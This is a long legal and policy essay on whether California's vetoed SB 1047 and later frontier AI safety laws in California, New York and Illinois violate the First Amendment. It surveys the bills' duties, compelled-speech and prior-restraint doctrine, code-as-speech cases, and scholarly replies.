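# First Amendment Objections to California's SB 1047 and Later State Frontier AI Laws

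## What the bills required and how courts test laws that touch speech

The First Amendment bars federal and state governments from abridging the freedom of speech. Since 2024, lawyers and companies have argued over how far it limits what states may require of the firms that build the most powerful AI systems. The dispute took shape around California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required those firms to test and safeguard their systems and to withhold dangerous ones. Opponents said that limiting the training and release of AI models limits speech. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. California, New York and Illinois then enacted laws that rely mainly on published safety documents. Opponents can object to these laws on a different ground, that requiring a company to publish something forces it to speak. No court is yet known to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to a frontier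 AI safety law.

### Frontier models, weights and open release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, like those behind well-known chatbots, trained with a very large amount of computing power. During training, software feeds the model huge quantities of text or images and gradually adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. The usual measure of a model's scale is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. SB 1047 and the later laws mostly set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

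In the spring of 2024, no model was thought to have crossed that threshold. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing that April, cited GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier models. But it quoted the bill's author as saying that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, so the bill was written for the next generation. The author's reason for counting operations was that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that size is a poor measure of danger, since a small model can do harm and a large one may be harmless.

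A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Once training ends, the weights are stored as a large computer file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

Developers release models in two main ways. Some keep the model closed, holding the weights on their own servers and letting customers use it through a website or a paid connection. Others publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. This is called an open-weight release, though the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the older term "open-source" in its June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. The committee wrote that outside experts can examine an open model but bad actors can also change it, while a closed model is harder to misuse and harder to inspect.

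Changing a model takes far less work than building one. Developers usually do it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. For GPT-4, the Assembly committee compared the 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, reportedly used in the original training with the roughly 200,000 it estimated were enough to begin changing the model's behaviour. The first figure came from leaked specifications that the committee warned might be unreliable, and the second was based on OpenAI's statement that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 new examples. Much of the dispute over SB 1047 arose because a developer that publishes its model's weights can't prevent this kind of alteration or recall the copies.

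### SB 1047 from introduction to veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. The Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May, and the Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August with 48 votes in favour, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day.

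Legislators had by then amended the text at least nine times. The last amendment in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates from 22 August, six days before the Assembly vote. Critics writing in April 2024 were therefore attacking a rather different bill from the one critics attacked in September.

The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) claims that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), his main objection was that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security".

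### What the final text required

The duties below come from the enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which is the version both houses passed. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The original developer's duties also applied to unmodified copies of its model and many modified ones.

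Before training began, the developer had to put reasonable cybersecurity in place to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut the model down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. In the protocol, the developer had to set out a procedure for testing whether the model, or an altered copy, posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for the mass-casualty or very costly harms it aimed to prevent. The developer also had to state when it would order a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish it, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information, and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request.

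A second group of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

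The developer's duties would have continued after release. From 2026 it would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. It would also have had to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, with the first due within 30 days of release. It would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about any safety incident, such as theft of the weights, that raised the risk of a critical harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would also have barred developers from punishing employees who told the state about dangers.

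The bill let the Attorney General enforce these requirements through civil lawsuits. A violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum first penalty would have been about $10 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how both compared with the practice of other developers of similar models.

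The bill thus combined two kinds of duty that First Amendment law treats differently. The safety duties were to test a model, safeguard it and, if necessary, withhold it. The disclosure duties were to publish the protocol and the audit report, and to file statements and incident reports with the state.

### How the amendments changed the bill

The March text required a developer to decide before training whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities in the model, and to certify a favourable finding under penalty of perjury. The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) made that step optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption", but kept the perjury clause. Developers without the exemption had to certify their compliance every year, also under penalty of perjury, so an executive who knowingly signed a false certificate would have committed a crime.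 The Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer cannot test a model that does not yet exist. In June the Assembly committee abolished the exemption, partly for that reason. The perjury clause lasted until August, and the enrolled bill required the signed statement of compliance instead.

The shutdown duty was narrowed in stages. In April, "full shutdown" meant stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in a person's custody, control or possession. Open-source developers feared they would have to build a kill switch into anything they published, or stop publishing. Amendments before the June hearing tried to exempt some licensed copies, but the Chamber of Commerce called the new wording hard to interpret and insufficient. The Assembly committee then rewrote the definition to exclude derivatives beyond the developer's control, and explained that the switch could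 be built into the hardware that trains or runs a model. In the enrolled version, the duty covered only training and the models and derivatives the developer controlled, so someone who had downloaded the weights would have kept a working copy.

The last change was to the safety standard. Through June the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August the phrase became "reasonable care", which shifted the standard from a statement about outcomes to the developer's conduct. California courts had long experience with care: the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis cites the existing Civil Code rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, citing the news site TechCrunch, reports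 both this change and the removal of the perjury clause, and adds that the AI company Anthropic had recommended a number of the August changes. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, presents the changes more favorably, as responses to concerns raised by industry, academics and open-source developers.

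One amendment, by contrast, made the bill stricter. Earlier drafts told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model while an unreasonable risk remained. The Assembly committee looked up the verb in Merriam-Webster and decided that it arguably required developers only to try their best. The committee substituted a flat prohibition, which remained in the final version of the bill.

### The laws that followed

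After the veto Newsom convened a working group on frontier models to draft a different approach, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts, and Wiener returned with a new bill. The later laws arrived in this order:

- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a year to the day after the veto.
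- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. It takes effect in January 2027.
- July 2026: Illinois enacted its SB 315.

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, finds that both laws use the same 10^26 threshold and have nearly identical requirements for a published frontier AI framework. In this document, a developer says how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk.

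### How a court tests a law that touches speech

A judge hearing a free speech challenge asks a series of questions about the law. The answers determine how strong a justification the state must offer, which often decides the case.

A judge must first decide whether the law regulates speech or conduct. Courts uphold an ordinary regulation of conduct if the legislature had any rational reason for it. A fire code that caps the number of people in a theatre regulates conduct, even though fewer people will see the play, while a rule about which plays the theatre may stage regulates speech. Many cases fall in between. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a man had burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court accepted for the sake of argument that the burning was partly expression, but it upheld his conviction because the government's reason for protecting draft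 cards had nothing to do with his message. The two sides in the SB 1047 debate first disagree about whether publishing model weights is more like staging a play or more like filling a theatre.

If the law does regulate speech, courts next ask whether it is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what someone says. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona town's sign code as content-based because it set one size limit for political signs, another for ideological signs and a much smaller one for signs directing people to events such as church services. A single size limit for all signs would have been content-neutral and much easier to defend. Courts are even more hostile to viewpoint discrimination, in which a law favours one side of a debate.

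Courts also consider whether a law stops people from speaking or makes them speak. The most severe way to stop speech is a prior restraint, a rule or order that blocks it before publication. Unlike a libel judgment, which comes after readers have seen the story, a prior restraint keeps them from seeing it at all, and courts presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused the Nixon administration's request to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In compelled speech, the government forces a person or company to say something. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not make a driver display the motto "Live Free or Die" on his licence plates, after the state had prosecuted him for covering it up.

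These answers lead to one of several tests.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to content-based laws, which means the state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass. A town's ban on yard signs criticising the mayor, for example, would fail this test. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, add that a law requiring a speaker to say something specific usually counts as content-based too, because it dictates the content.

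Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral rules about when, where or how people speak. The state must show that the rule serves a substantial interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. The rule need not be the least restrictive option, but it must leave people other good ways to communicate. Noise limits are the standard example. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld New York City's requirement that performers at a Central Park bandshell use the city's sound equipment and technician, because it controlled the volume regardless of what the band played.

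Courts review restrictions on commercial speech, which mostly means advertising, under a form of intermediate scrutiny set out in *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a New York ban on advertisements that promoted the use of electricity. A state may ban advertising that is misleading or that promotes something illegal. To restrict any other advertising, it must have a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary. In *44 Liquormart* (1996), the Supreme Court applied this test and struck down a Rhode Island law that banned shops from advertising liquor prices in order to reduce drinking.

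The most lenient of these tests applies to some disclosures that states require of businesses. It comes from *Zauderer* (1985), in which an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a required disclosure stands if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome. Country-of-origin labels on meat are a familiar example. Most disclosure laws survive under this test, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note, so both sides fight hard over whether it applies. Some judges would limit it to advertising that might otherwise deceive people, and it does not apply outside commercial speech.

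The last question is how broadly the challenger attacks the law. In an as-applied challenge, a company argues that applying the law to it is unconstitutional. In a facial challenge, it asks the court to strike down the law, or one of its provisions, for everyone. Outside speech cases, a facial challenger must usually show that the law has no valid applications. In First Amendment cases, the challenger need only show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial in number relative to its legitimate ones.

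Even the lower standard is hard to meet, because it requires working out all of a law's applications. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), trade groups brought facial challenges to Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had concentrated on the main feeds of the largest platforms and had not considered how the laws would affect, for example, direct messages or online marketplaces. A company suing over SB 1047 would have faced a similar task. The ban on releasing a dangerous model would have applied both to a developer that wanted to publish its weights and to one that kept them on its own servers and sold access, and a court might well have seen more speech in the first case.

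## The case that SB 1047 restricted speech

Several courts have held that computer code is speech. Opponents who raised the First Amendment against SB 1047 argued that a model's weights are a form of code, so a developer that posts them online for anyone to download is publishing, as a newspaper does when it prints a story. They argued that SB 1047 would have imposed a prior restraint by forbidding that publication until the developer had met the state's safety conditions.

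Rinehart's *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made the fuller version of this argument. It relied on two cases about encryption software and concluded that a lot of the bill was "probably illegal under the First Amendment anyway". *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, an undated campaign page by the trade group Chamber of Progress, called the bill an unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of code. It cited two Supreme Court cases, one about online indecency and the other about video games.

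### Three cases about computer code

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read, along with a paper explaining the idea. Federal export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, and posting the code online counted as exporting it because people abroad could read it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995 with backing from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group.

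In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, as mathematicians use equations. It found that the licensing rules were a prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse, faced no firm deadline for a final decision, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The majority kept its ruling narrow and noted that much software is surely not expressive.

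That opinion no longer counts as precedent. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government loosened its export rules a few months later, the rehearing never took place, and the case ended in 2003 without a new appellate ruling. Rinehart calls *Bernstein* "the benchmark" and does not mention the withdrawal. A company suing over SB 1047 in California could have used the withdrawn opinion's reasoning, but no judge there would have had to follow it.

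*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law, though only in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states. Peter Junger, who taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but would need a licence to export it electronically. A district judge ruled for the government because he thought encryption code was mainly functional and expressed little. The Sixth Circuit reversed him, comparing source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

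Junger's victory was limited. The Sixth Circuit indicated that intermediate scrutiny was the right test and that a judge applying it should consider what the code can do. Because the government had changed the rules in the meantime, the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were constitutional. Rinehart quotes the court's statement that source code is protected but leaves out the intermediate scrutiny test.

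Developers can draw their broadest definition of speech from *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), but the case is also their biggest problem. In November 1999, Eric Corley posted a program called DeCSS on the website of his hacker magazine, *2600*. The program unlocked the encryption that film studios used to prevent DVD copying. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 federal law that bans trafficking in tools for defeating copy protection. A judge ordered him to take the program down and to stop knowingly linking to sites that offered it.

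On appeal, the Second Circuit in New York agreed with Corley that code is speech. The court reasoned that a program can inform a reader even though a computer can also run it, just as a recipe is still speech even though the cook needs an oven. It applied this to object code too, the ones and zeros that a machine executes, because a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would still be a novel.

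The court nevertheless upheld the order against Corley. It distinguished the information DeCSS conveyed to programmers from the program's function, which was to unlock films. Because Congress had targeted the unlocking and not what the code expressed, the court treated the law as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. It found that the studios' property needed the protection. Corley could still write about DeCSS and criticise the law, but he could not post the program.

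If a court followed *Corley* in a case about SB 1047, a developer could lose even if the court agreed that weights are speech. California would argue that it was regulating what a dangerous model can do. Neither Rinehart's article nor Chamber of Progress' campaign page addresses *Corley*.

### From source code to weights

None of these three cases involved anything like model weights, so the objectors have to extend them to cover weights. Jeremy Howard, a developer and co-founder of the AI research company Answer.AI, distinguished release from deployment in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). Release means handing over the weights and the code that runs them, while deployment means running the model as part of a product.

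Howard printed the first ten weights of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. They are small decimals such as 0.0005 and -0.0016. The code that runs the model is fewer than 300 lines long. A company that releases a model is therefore distributing a list of numbers and a short text file, and nothing dangerous can happen until someone runs them. Howard was making a policy argument, but a lawyer arguing that release is publication would start from the same facts.

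*Corley* helps answer the objection that numbers do not look like speech, because the court did not think the form of the information mattered. It is harder to show that weights convey information to anyone, but the objectors can point to researchers who study weights to learn how models work. A June 2024 coalition letter on the website of the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) claimed that open models had played an essential role in safety research and in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. On that account, weights resemble Snuffle, which also meant nothing to most people but conveyed scientific information to specialists.

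The comparison has a weakness, because Bernstein wrote Snuffle himself to express an idea, whereas a developer sets up the training and software produces the model's billions of numbers. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024), a reply to the critics by three law professors, bases its case on that difference. It also describes a separate theory that a model's outputs are protected speech.

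### What *Reno* and *Brown* add

Chamber of Progress instead cited the Supreme Court's decisions in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). It claimed that the Court has consistently recognised electronic communications, "including programming language", as protected speech.

In *Reno* the Court struck down parts of a 1996 federal law that made it a crime to send or display indecent material online where children could see it. It gave online speech the same full protection as print. In *Brown* it struck down a California law that banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors. The Court reasoned that games convey ideas through characters, dialogue and plots, as books and films do, and that the basic principles of free speech do not change when a new medium appears. It also refused to let California create a new category of unprotected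 speech for violent material aimed at children.

The speech in *Reno* was what people wrote and posted, and in *Brown* it was the game as the player saw and heard it, so neither decision was about computer code. The two cases do support the more general point that a legislature can't give speech less protection because the technology is new or because it thinks the speech is harmful. But they help a developer only after it has shown that its weights are speech, and to show that it needs the lower-court cases on code.

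### Whether the release rule was a prior restraint

Howard argued that requiring a developer to show that a model will stay safe after release amounts to a ban on release, because users can change a released model so much with so little training that no developer could ever show this. He gave the example of Dolphin, whose makers fine-tuned the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B in about 0.03 percent of the time its original training had taken. Qwen 2's output had called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a complete lie, while Dolphin's output described the camps and the abuses in them.

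Howard was writing about the June draft, before the standard changed from reasonable assurance to reasonable care. The final bill blocked a release only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A developer could have published a model's weights if tests showed that the model could not help much with a weapon or a major cyberattack, even after fine-tuning. Howard's point holds for models that failed those tests. The developer would probably have had to keep such a model closed, because no safeguard built into published weights is certain to survive.

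A law can ban publication without being a prior restraint. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court described prior restraints as orders by officials or judges that forbid a communication before it happens, as distinct from punishment afterwards. The export rules in *Bernstein* required a scientist to ask an official for permission and wait for an answer. Under the final version of SB 1047, developers did not need an official's approval to release a model. They tested the model, judged the risk themselves and decided whether the law allowed its release, knowing that the Attorney General might sue. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection denied that the bill created a "state-sponsored licensing regime".

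The objectors had a better case against earlier drafts. The draft that Rinehart read in May barred developers from beginning to train a model if it might give someone the means to cause a critical harm. That rule would have stopped a developer from creating the weights at all, which fits Chamber of Progress' complaint about the creation of speech. Rinehart also quoted John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who saw a "good (though untested) argument" that the First Amendment protects training a large model on lawfully obtained data.

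The June draft came closest to requiring a licence. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by a new state agency before it used or released a covered model. This requirement for approval before release was much like the one in *Bernstein*. The final bill replaced the certificate with a yearly audit.

Even so, the final bill let the Attorney General ask a court for an order against a developer. If weights are speech, an order not to post them would be a prior restraint in the ordinary sense. California would then rely on *Corley*, where the Second Circuit upheld an order barring a publisher from posting code.

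### The sworn certification and the shutdown switch

SB 1047 would also have made developers put things in writing. Until August 2024, the drafts required them to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and opponents attacked this more often than any limit on publishing. In a March letter, Chamber of Progress (2024) complained that the bill forced developers "to engage in speculative fiction about imagined threats". Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* objected that an executive would have to sign a statement about every future use of a model, and that criminal liability would depend on an ambiguous definition of harm. The newsletter From the New World warned that the bill would imprison developers who failed to predict how people would use their models.

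These opponents objected that the certification was vague, premature and dangerous to sign. None of them argued that it was compelled speech, although that argument is easy to make from *Wooley v. Maynard*, the licence-plate case. In Lawfare, Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that a government regulates a company's speech when it makes the company publish information about its products. The July draft of SB 1047 required developers to describe to the state, under penalty of perjury, the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms their models might reasonably cause, even if they thought such harms were science fiction.

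The perjury clause makes the compelled-speech argument sound stronger than it is. An executive whose honest prediction proved wrong would not have committed perjury. Governments also routinely require sworn statements, as on tax returns, and developers would have sent the certification to a state agency rather than publishing it. The requirement to publish a safety protocol raises a more serious compelled-speech question, but the bill's opponents did not address it in 2024.

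In September, Rinehart raised a different objection in *California's High-Stakes AI Bill Lacks Legal Awareness*. He claimed that "mandating a killswitch inherently involves the First Amendment", but did not explain why. His reasoning was probably that if code is speech, an order to write code is an order to speak. Apple made this argument in 2016, after a judge ordered it to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way and the government dropped the case, so no court ruled on the point. The argument would have been hard to apply to SB 1047, because a developer could have met the shutdown duty by building a switch into its hardware.

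### How prominent the speech argument was

The First Amendment was a minor theme in the campaign against the bill. Even Chamber of Progress' campaign page lists it last of four objections, after harm to startups, vague requirements and the threat of prison for perjury. The group's March letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee contains no constitutional claim.

On 28 August, the day the Assembly passed the bill, eight organisations asked Newsom to veto it. They included NetChoice (2024), TechFreedom, the R Street Institute and Chamber of Progress. Their joint letter contains no free speech argument, although NetChoice had helped bring the First Amendment challenge in *Moody*. The signers objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, that the harms were "entirely theoretical" and that compliance would cost too much.

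The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investor in nearly 100 AI companies, made the most detailed legal case. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener on 2 August and listed seven flaws in the bill, including new civil liability, criminal penalties, vagueness, the shutdown requirement and unfair treatment of open-source models.

The letter makes constitutional claims, but none of them concern speech. Ramaswamy argued that the bill would burden interstate trade far more than it helped California, in breach of limits that courts draw from the Constitution's Commerce Clause, and that it reached beyond California's borders because it did not require a developer to have any connection with the state. He also warned that it might be unconstitutionally vague, a particular danger in a law with criminal penalties. He cited *Reno* once, in a footnote, to support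 the point that an unclear law discourages people from acting. Ramaswamy wrote that American businesses had been free to "research, develop, innovate, and publish" with little regulation before a product reached the public, but he presented this as a reason for America's success, not as a right.

Congress could pass the same bill without facing the objections about interstate commerce and state borders, which apply only to states, but it would still face a First Amendment objection. Rinehart saw First Amendment problems with "all AI regulation", yet in the same article he suggested that the federal government should regulate these models if they really were so dangerous.

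In its March 2024 letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) made no First Amendment claim and did not mention *Bernstein*, even though it had supported Bernstein in the 1990s and might have been expected to lead the speech argument. It said it would support the bill if the legislature cut everything except the plan for a public computing cluster. It called risk assessment good practice that "should be standard", but objected to unclear definitions, criminal penalties for "failing to predict the future correctly" and the loss of privacy from making computing companies identify their customers. It also warned of government control over models that people use lawfully.

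Rinehart thought that hardly anyone was paying attention to the First Amendment problem. He had spoken to about a dozen people campaigning for the bill, and by his account only one knew of the problem, from reading his work.

The idea seems to have been more common as a feeling among developers than as a legal claim. In June 2024 the technology site Gizmodo wrote that it was unclear whether AI was free speech. According to its article *AI’s Future Hangs in the Balance With California Law*, many people in the AI community saw open-source AI as a sort of free speech. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told the site that the bill was like trying to "clamp down progress on the printing press". The long legal letter that his firm sent Wiener less than two months later did not include that argument.

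### Policy objections to limits on open release

Far more opponents objected that the bill would stop companies from publishing powerful models, and that this would be a mistake whether or not it was constitutional. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) publicised a statement in which academics cited "chilling effects for open-source model releases" that would harm research. Mozilla (2024), EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which all develop or distribute open software and models, supported the goal of responsible AI but asked Wiener to change the bill to avoid harming the open-source community. The coalition letter from June said the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier.

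Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, compared the duty to trace a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, which publishes image-generating models. He wrote that users had downloaded Llama 3 more than eight million times in the previous month, and that no developer could keep track of what they all did with it. *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that developers would keep their models closed for fear of lawsuits. Neither article claims that the bill violated the First Amendment.

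Much of this language comes from free speech law. In a First Amendment case, a chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech because they fear punishment. Evidence that the bill would discourage researchers and companies from publishing would have helped a lawyer argue that the law was too broad. But the opponents who gathered that evidence used it to show that the bill would slow research and strengthen companies with closed models.

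A legislature can answer such objections by changing the bill. Brooks asked for "targeted adjustments to a handful of provisions". Howard proposed that California regulate the deployment of models but not their release. That would also have removed most of the speech problem, because the state would have been regulating the operation of a product. Wiener kept the limit on release through every amendment. He had a reason to, because once a developer has published the weights of a dangerous model, a rule about deployment binds only users who choose to obey it.

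## The reply that SB 1047 regulated what models do

Law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein answered the speech argument on 7 June 2024, less than three weeks after the Senate passed SB 1047. They disagreed about whether the bill was good policy, but all thought the First Amendment criticism was "quite weak". Rozenshtein had argued in a Lawfare essay earlier that year that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute machine-learning models.

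Salib and colleagues argued that weights are almost never anyone's expression, and that the bill restricted them because of what they enable people to do. If a judge fully accepted the first claim, the bill's limits on weights would need only a rational justification, like any other safety rule. If the judge had doubts, the second claim would still keep the case under intermediate scrutiny, which the professors thought the bill would easily pass.

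### Why the professors do not count weights as expression

Salib and colleagues start by arguing that no person writes a model's weights, since training software sets their values, and that no person can read them. They note that leading experts needed months of work and a great deal of computing power to begin to understand one medium-sized model, probably a reference to Anthropic's May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Neither the developer who posts weights nor the person who downloads them therefore has much idea what the raw numbers might communicate.

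The professors then applied the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, from *Spence v. Washington* (1974). In May 1970, after American troops entered Cambodia and the National Guard killed four students at Kent State, a college student taped a peace symbol to an American flag and hung it upside down from his window. The state convicted him of misusing the flag. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because he had intended to convey a particular message and passers-by were very likely to understand it. The professors argued that weights meet neither condition.

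*Spence* is a slightly awkward choice because courts use it to decide whether an act, such as hanging a flag, counts as speech, and they do not apply it to books or music. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court said that if protection depended on a clear message, it would not cover Jackson Pollock's paintings or Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse. A developer would argue that a file of weights is a document, so *Spence* does not apply.

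It could add *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Court struck down Vermont's limits on selling pharmacy records that showed which drugs each doctor prescribed. Nobody had compiled those records to express an idea, yet the Court saw a strong argument that the data was speech. But the buyers in *Sorrell* wanted the information in the records, whereas most people who download weights never look at the numbers and only want to run the model. I think that difference favours the professors, though no court has ruled on it.

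### Instructions that work without a reader

The professors' case is stronger when it relies on what weights do. The closest appellate precedent is *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), which the Second Circuit decided a year before *Corley*. Anthony Vartuli's company sold Recurrence, a computer program that generated signals for customers to buy and sell currency futures. In its advertising, the company urged customers to follow every signal without second-guessing it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates those markets at the federal level, said the company had to register as a trading adviser. The company replied that the program's signals were speech.

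The Second Circuit disagreed. Because customers were supposed to obey the signals mechanically, the court saw no real difference between a program that instructs a person and one that instructs a computer chip. On that reasoning, a file that makes a computer behave in a certain way gets no protection for that function. But *Vartuli* did not decide whether code is speech when one programmer shows it to another, which was the question in *Corley*.

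Files for printing guns resemble weights more closely, since people download them to run a machine. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for a plastic pistol, and the State Department told it to take them down while officials decided whether it needed an export licence. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused, 2–1, to block the government's rules while the case continued. The majority gave more weight to national security than to the company's interest in publishing, and did not decide whether the files were speech. Judge Edith Jones dissented. She thought the files were speech and that the government had imposed a prior restraint.

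A trial judge went further in *Rigby v. Jennings* (2022). Delaware had made it a crime to give unlicensed people computer files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. The judge blocked parts of the same law on making and possessing guns without serial numbers, because she thought they probably violated the Second Amendment. She left the ban on files in place, reasoning that it regulated the files because of what they do. California could have cited *Rigby* to defend SB 1047, but a trial judge's ruling binds no other court.

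The comparison with guns is also imperfect because a pistol file is used to make a pistol, while a model that could help someone build a weapon could also write a sermon or translate a contract. Blocking the model's release would have stopped far more lawful activity than Delaware's ban did.

### Why intermediate scrutiny would be enough

Salib and colleagues argue that if a court found weights to be partly expressive, it should apply the test from *O'Brien*, the draft-card case. That test is intermediate scrutiny with the added condition that the state's interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.

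The professors readily concluded that the state has a substantial interest in preventing mass casualties, since the Supreme Court has accepted even keeping television available and preventing petty crime as substantial interests.

The harder question is whether California had enough evidence of harm. In the television case, *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the justices' lead opinion also required the government to show that the harm it feared was real, not conjectural. SB 1047's opponents had called the harms it was meant to prevent theoretical, and no AI model had caused one. California would have relied on the sort of evidence Wiener gave in August to Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress who had criticised the bill. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified help with chemical, biological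 and nuclear weapons as a possible threat from their own models. He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Courts usually give legislatures some room to predict harm, so this evidence would probably have been enough.

On the fit between the rule and its purpose, Salib and colleagues conceded that the bill would restrict some open-weight releases. They thought this acceptable because the restriction applied only to models that the developer could not show to be reasonably safe.

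They even accepted that the rule might keep a model off the market. In their example, the state requires safety experts to try to make a new model design a bioweapon, and they succeed. If the developer has no reliable way to prevent this, it must either control access tightly or shelve the model until safety methods improve. The professors compared this to a burn ban in a dry year, which temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies but doesn't ban protest.

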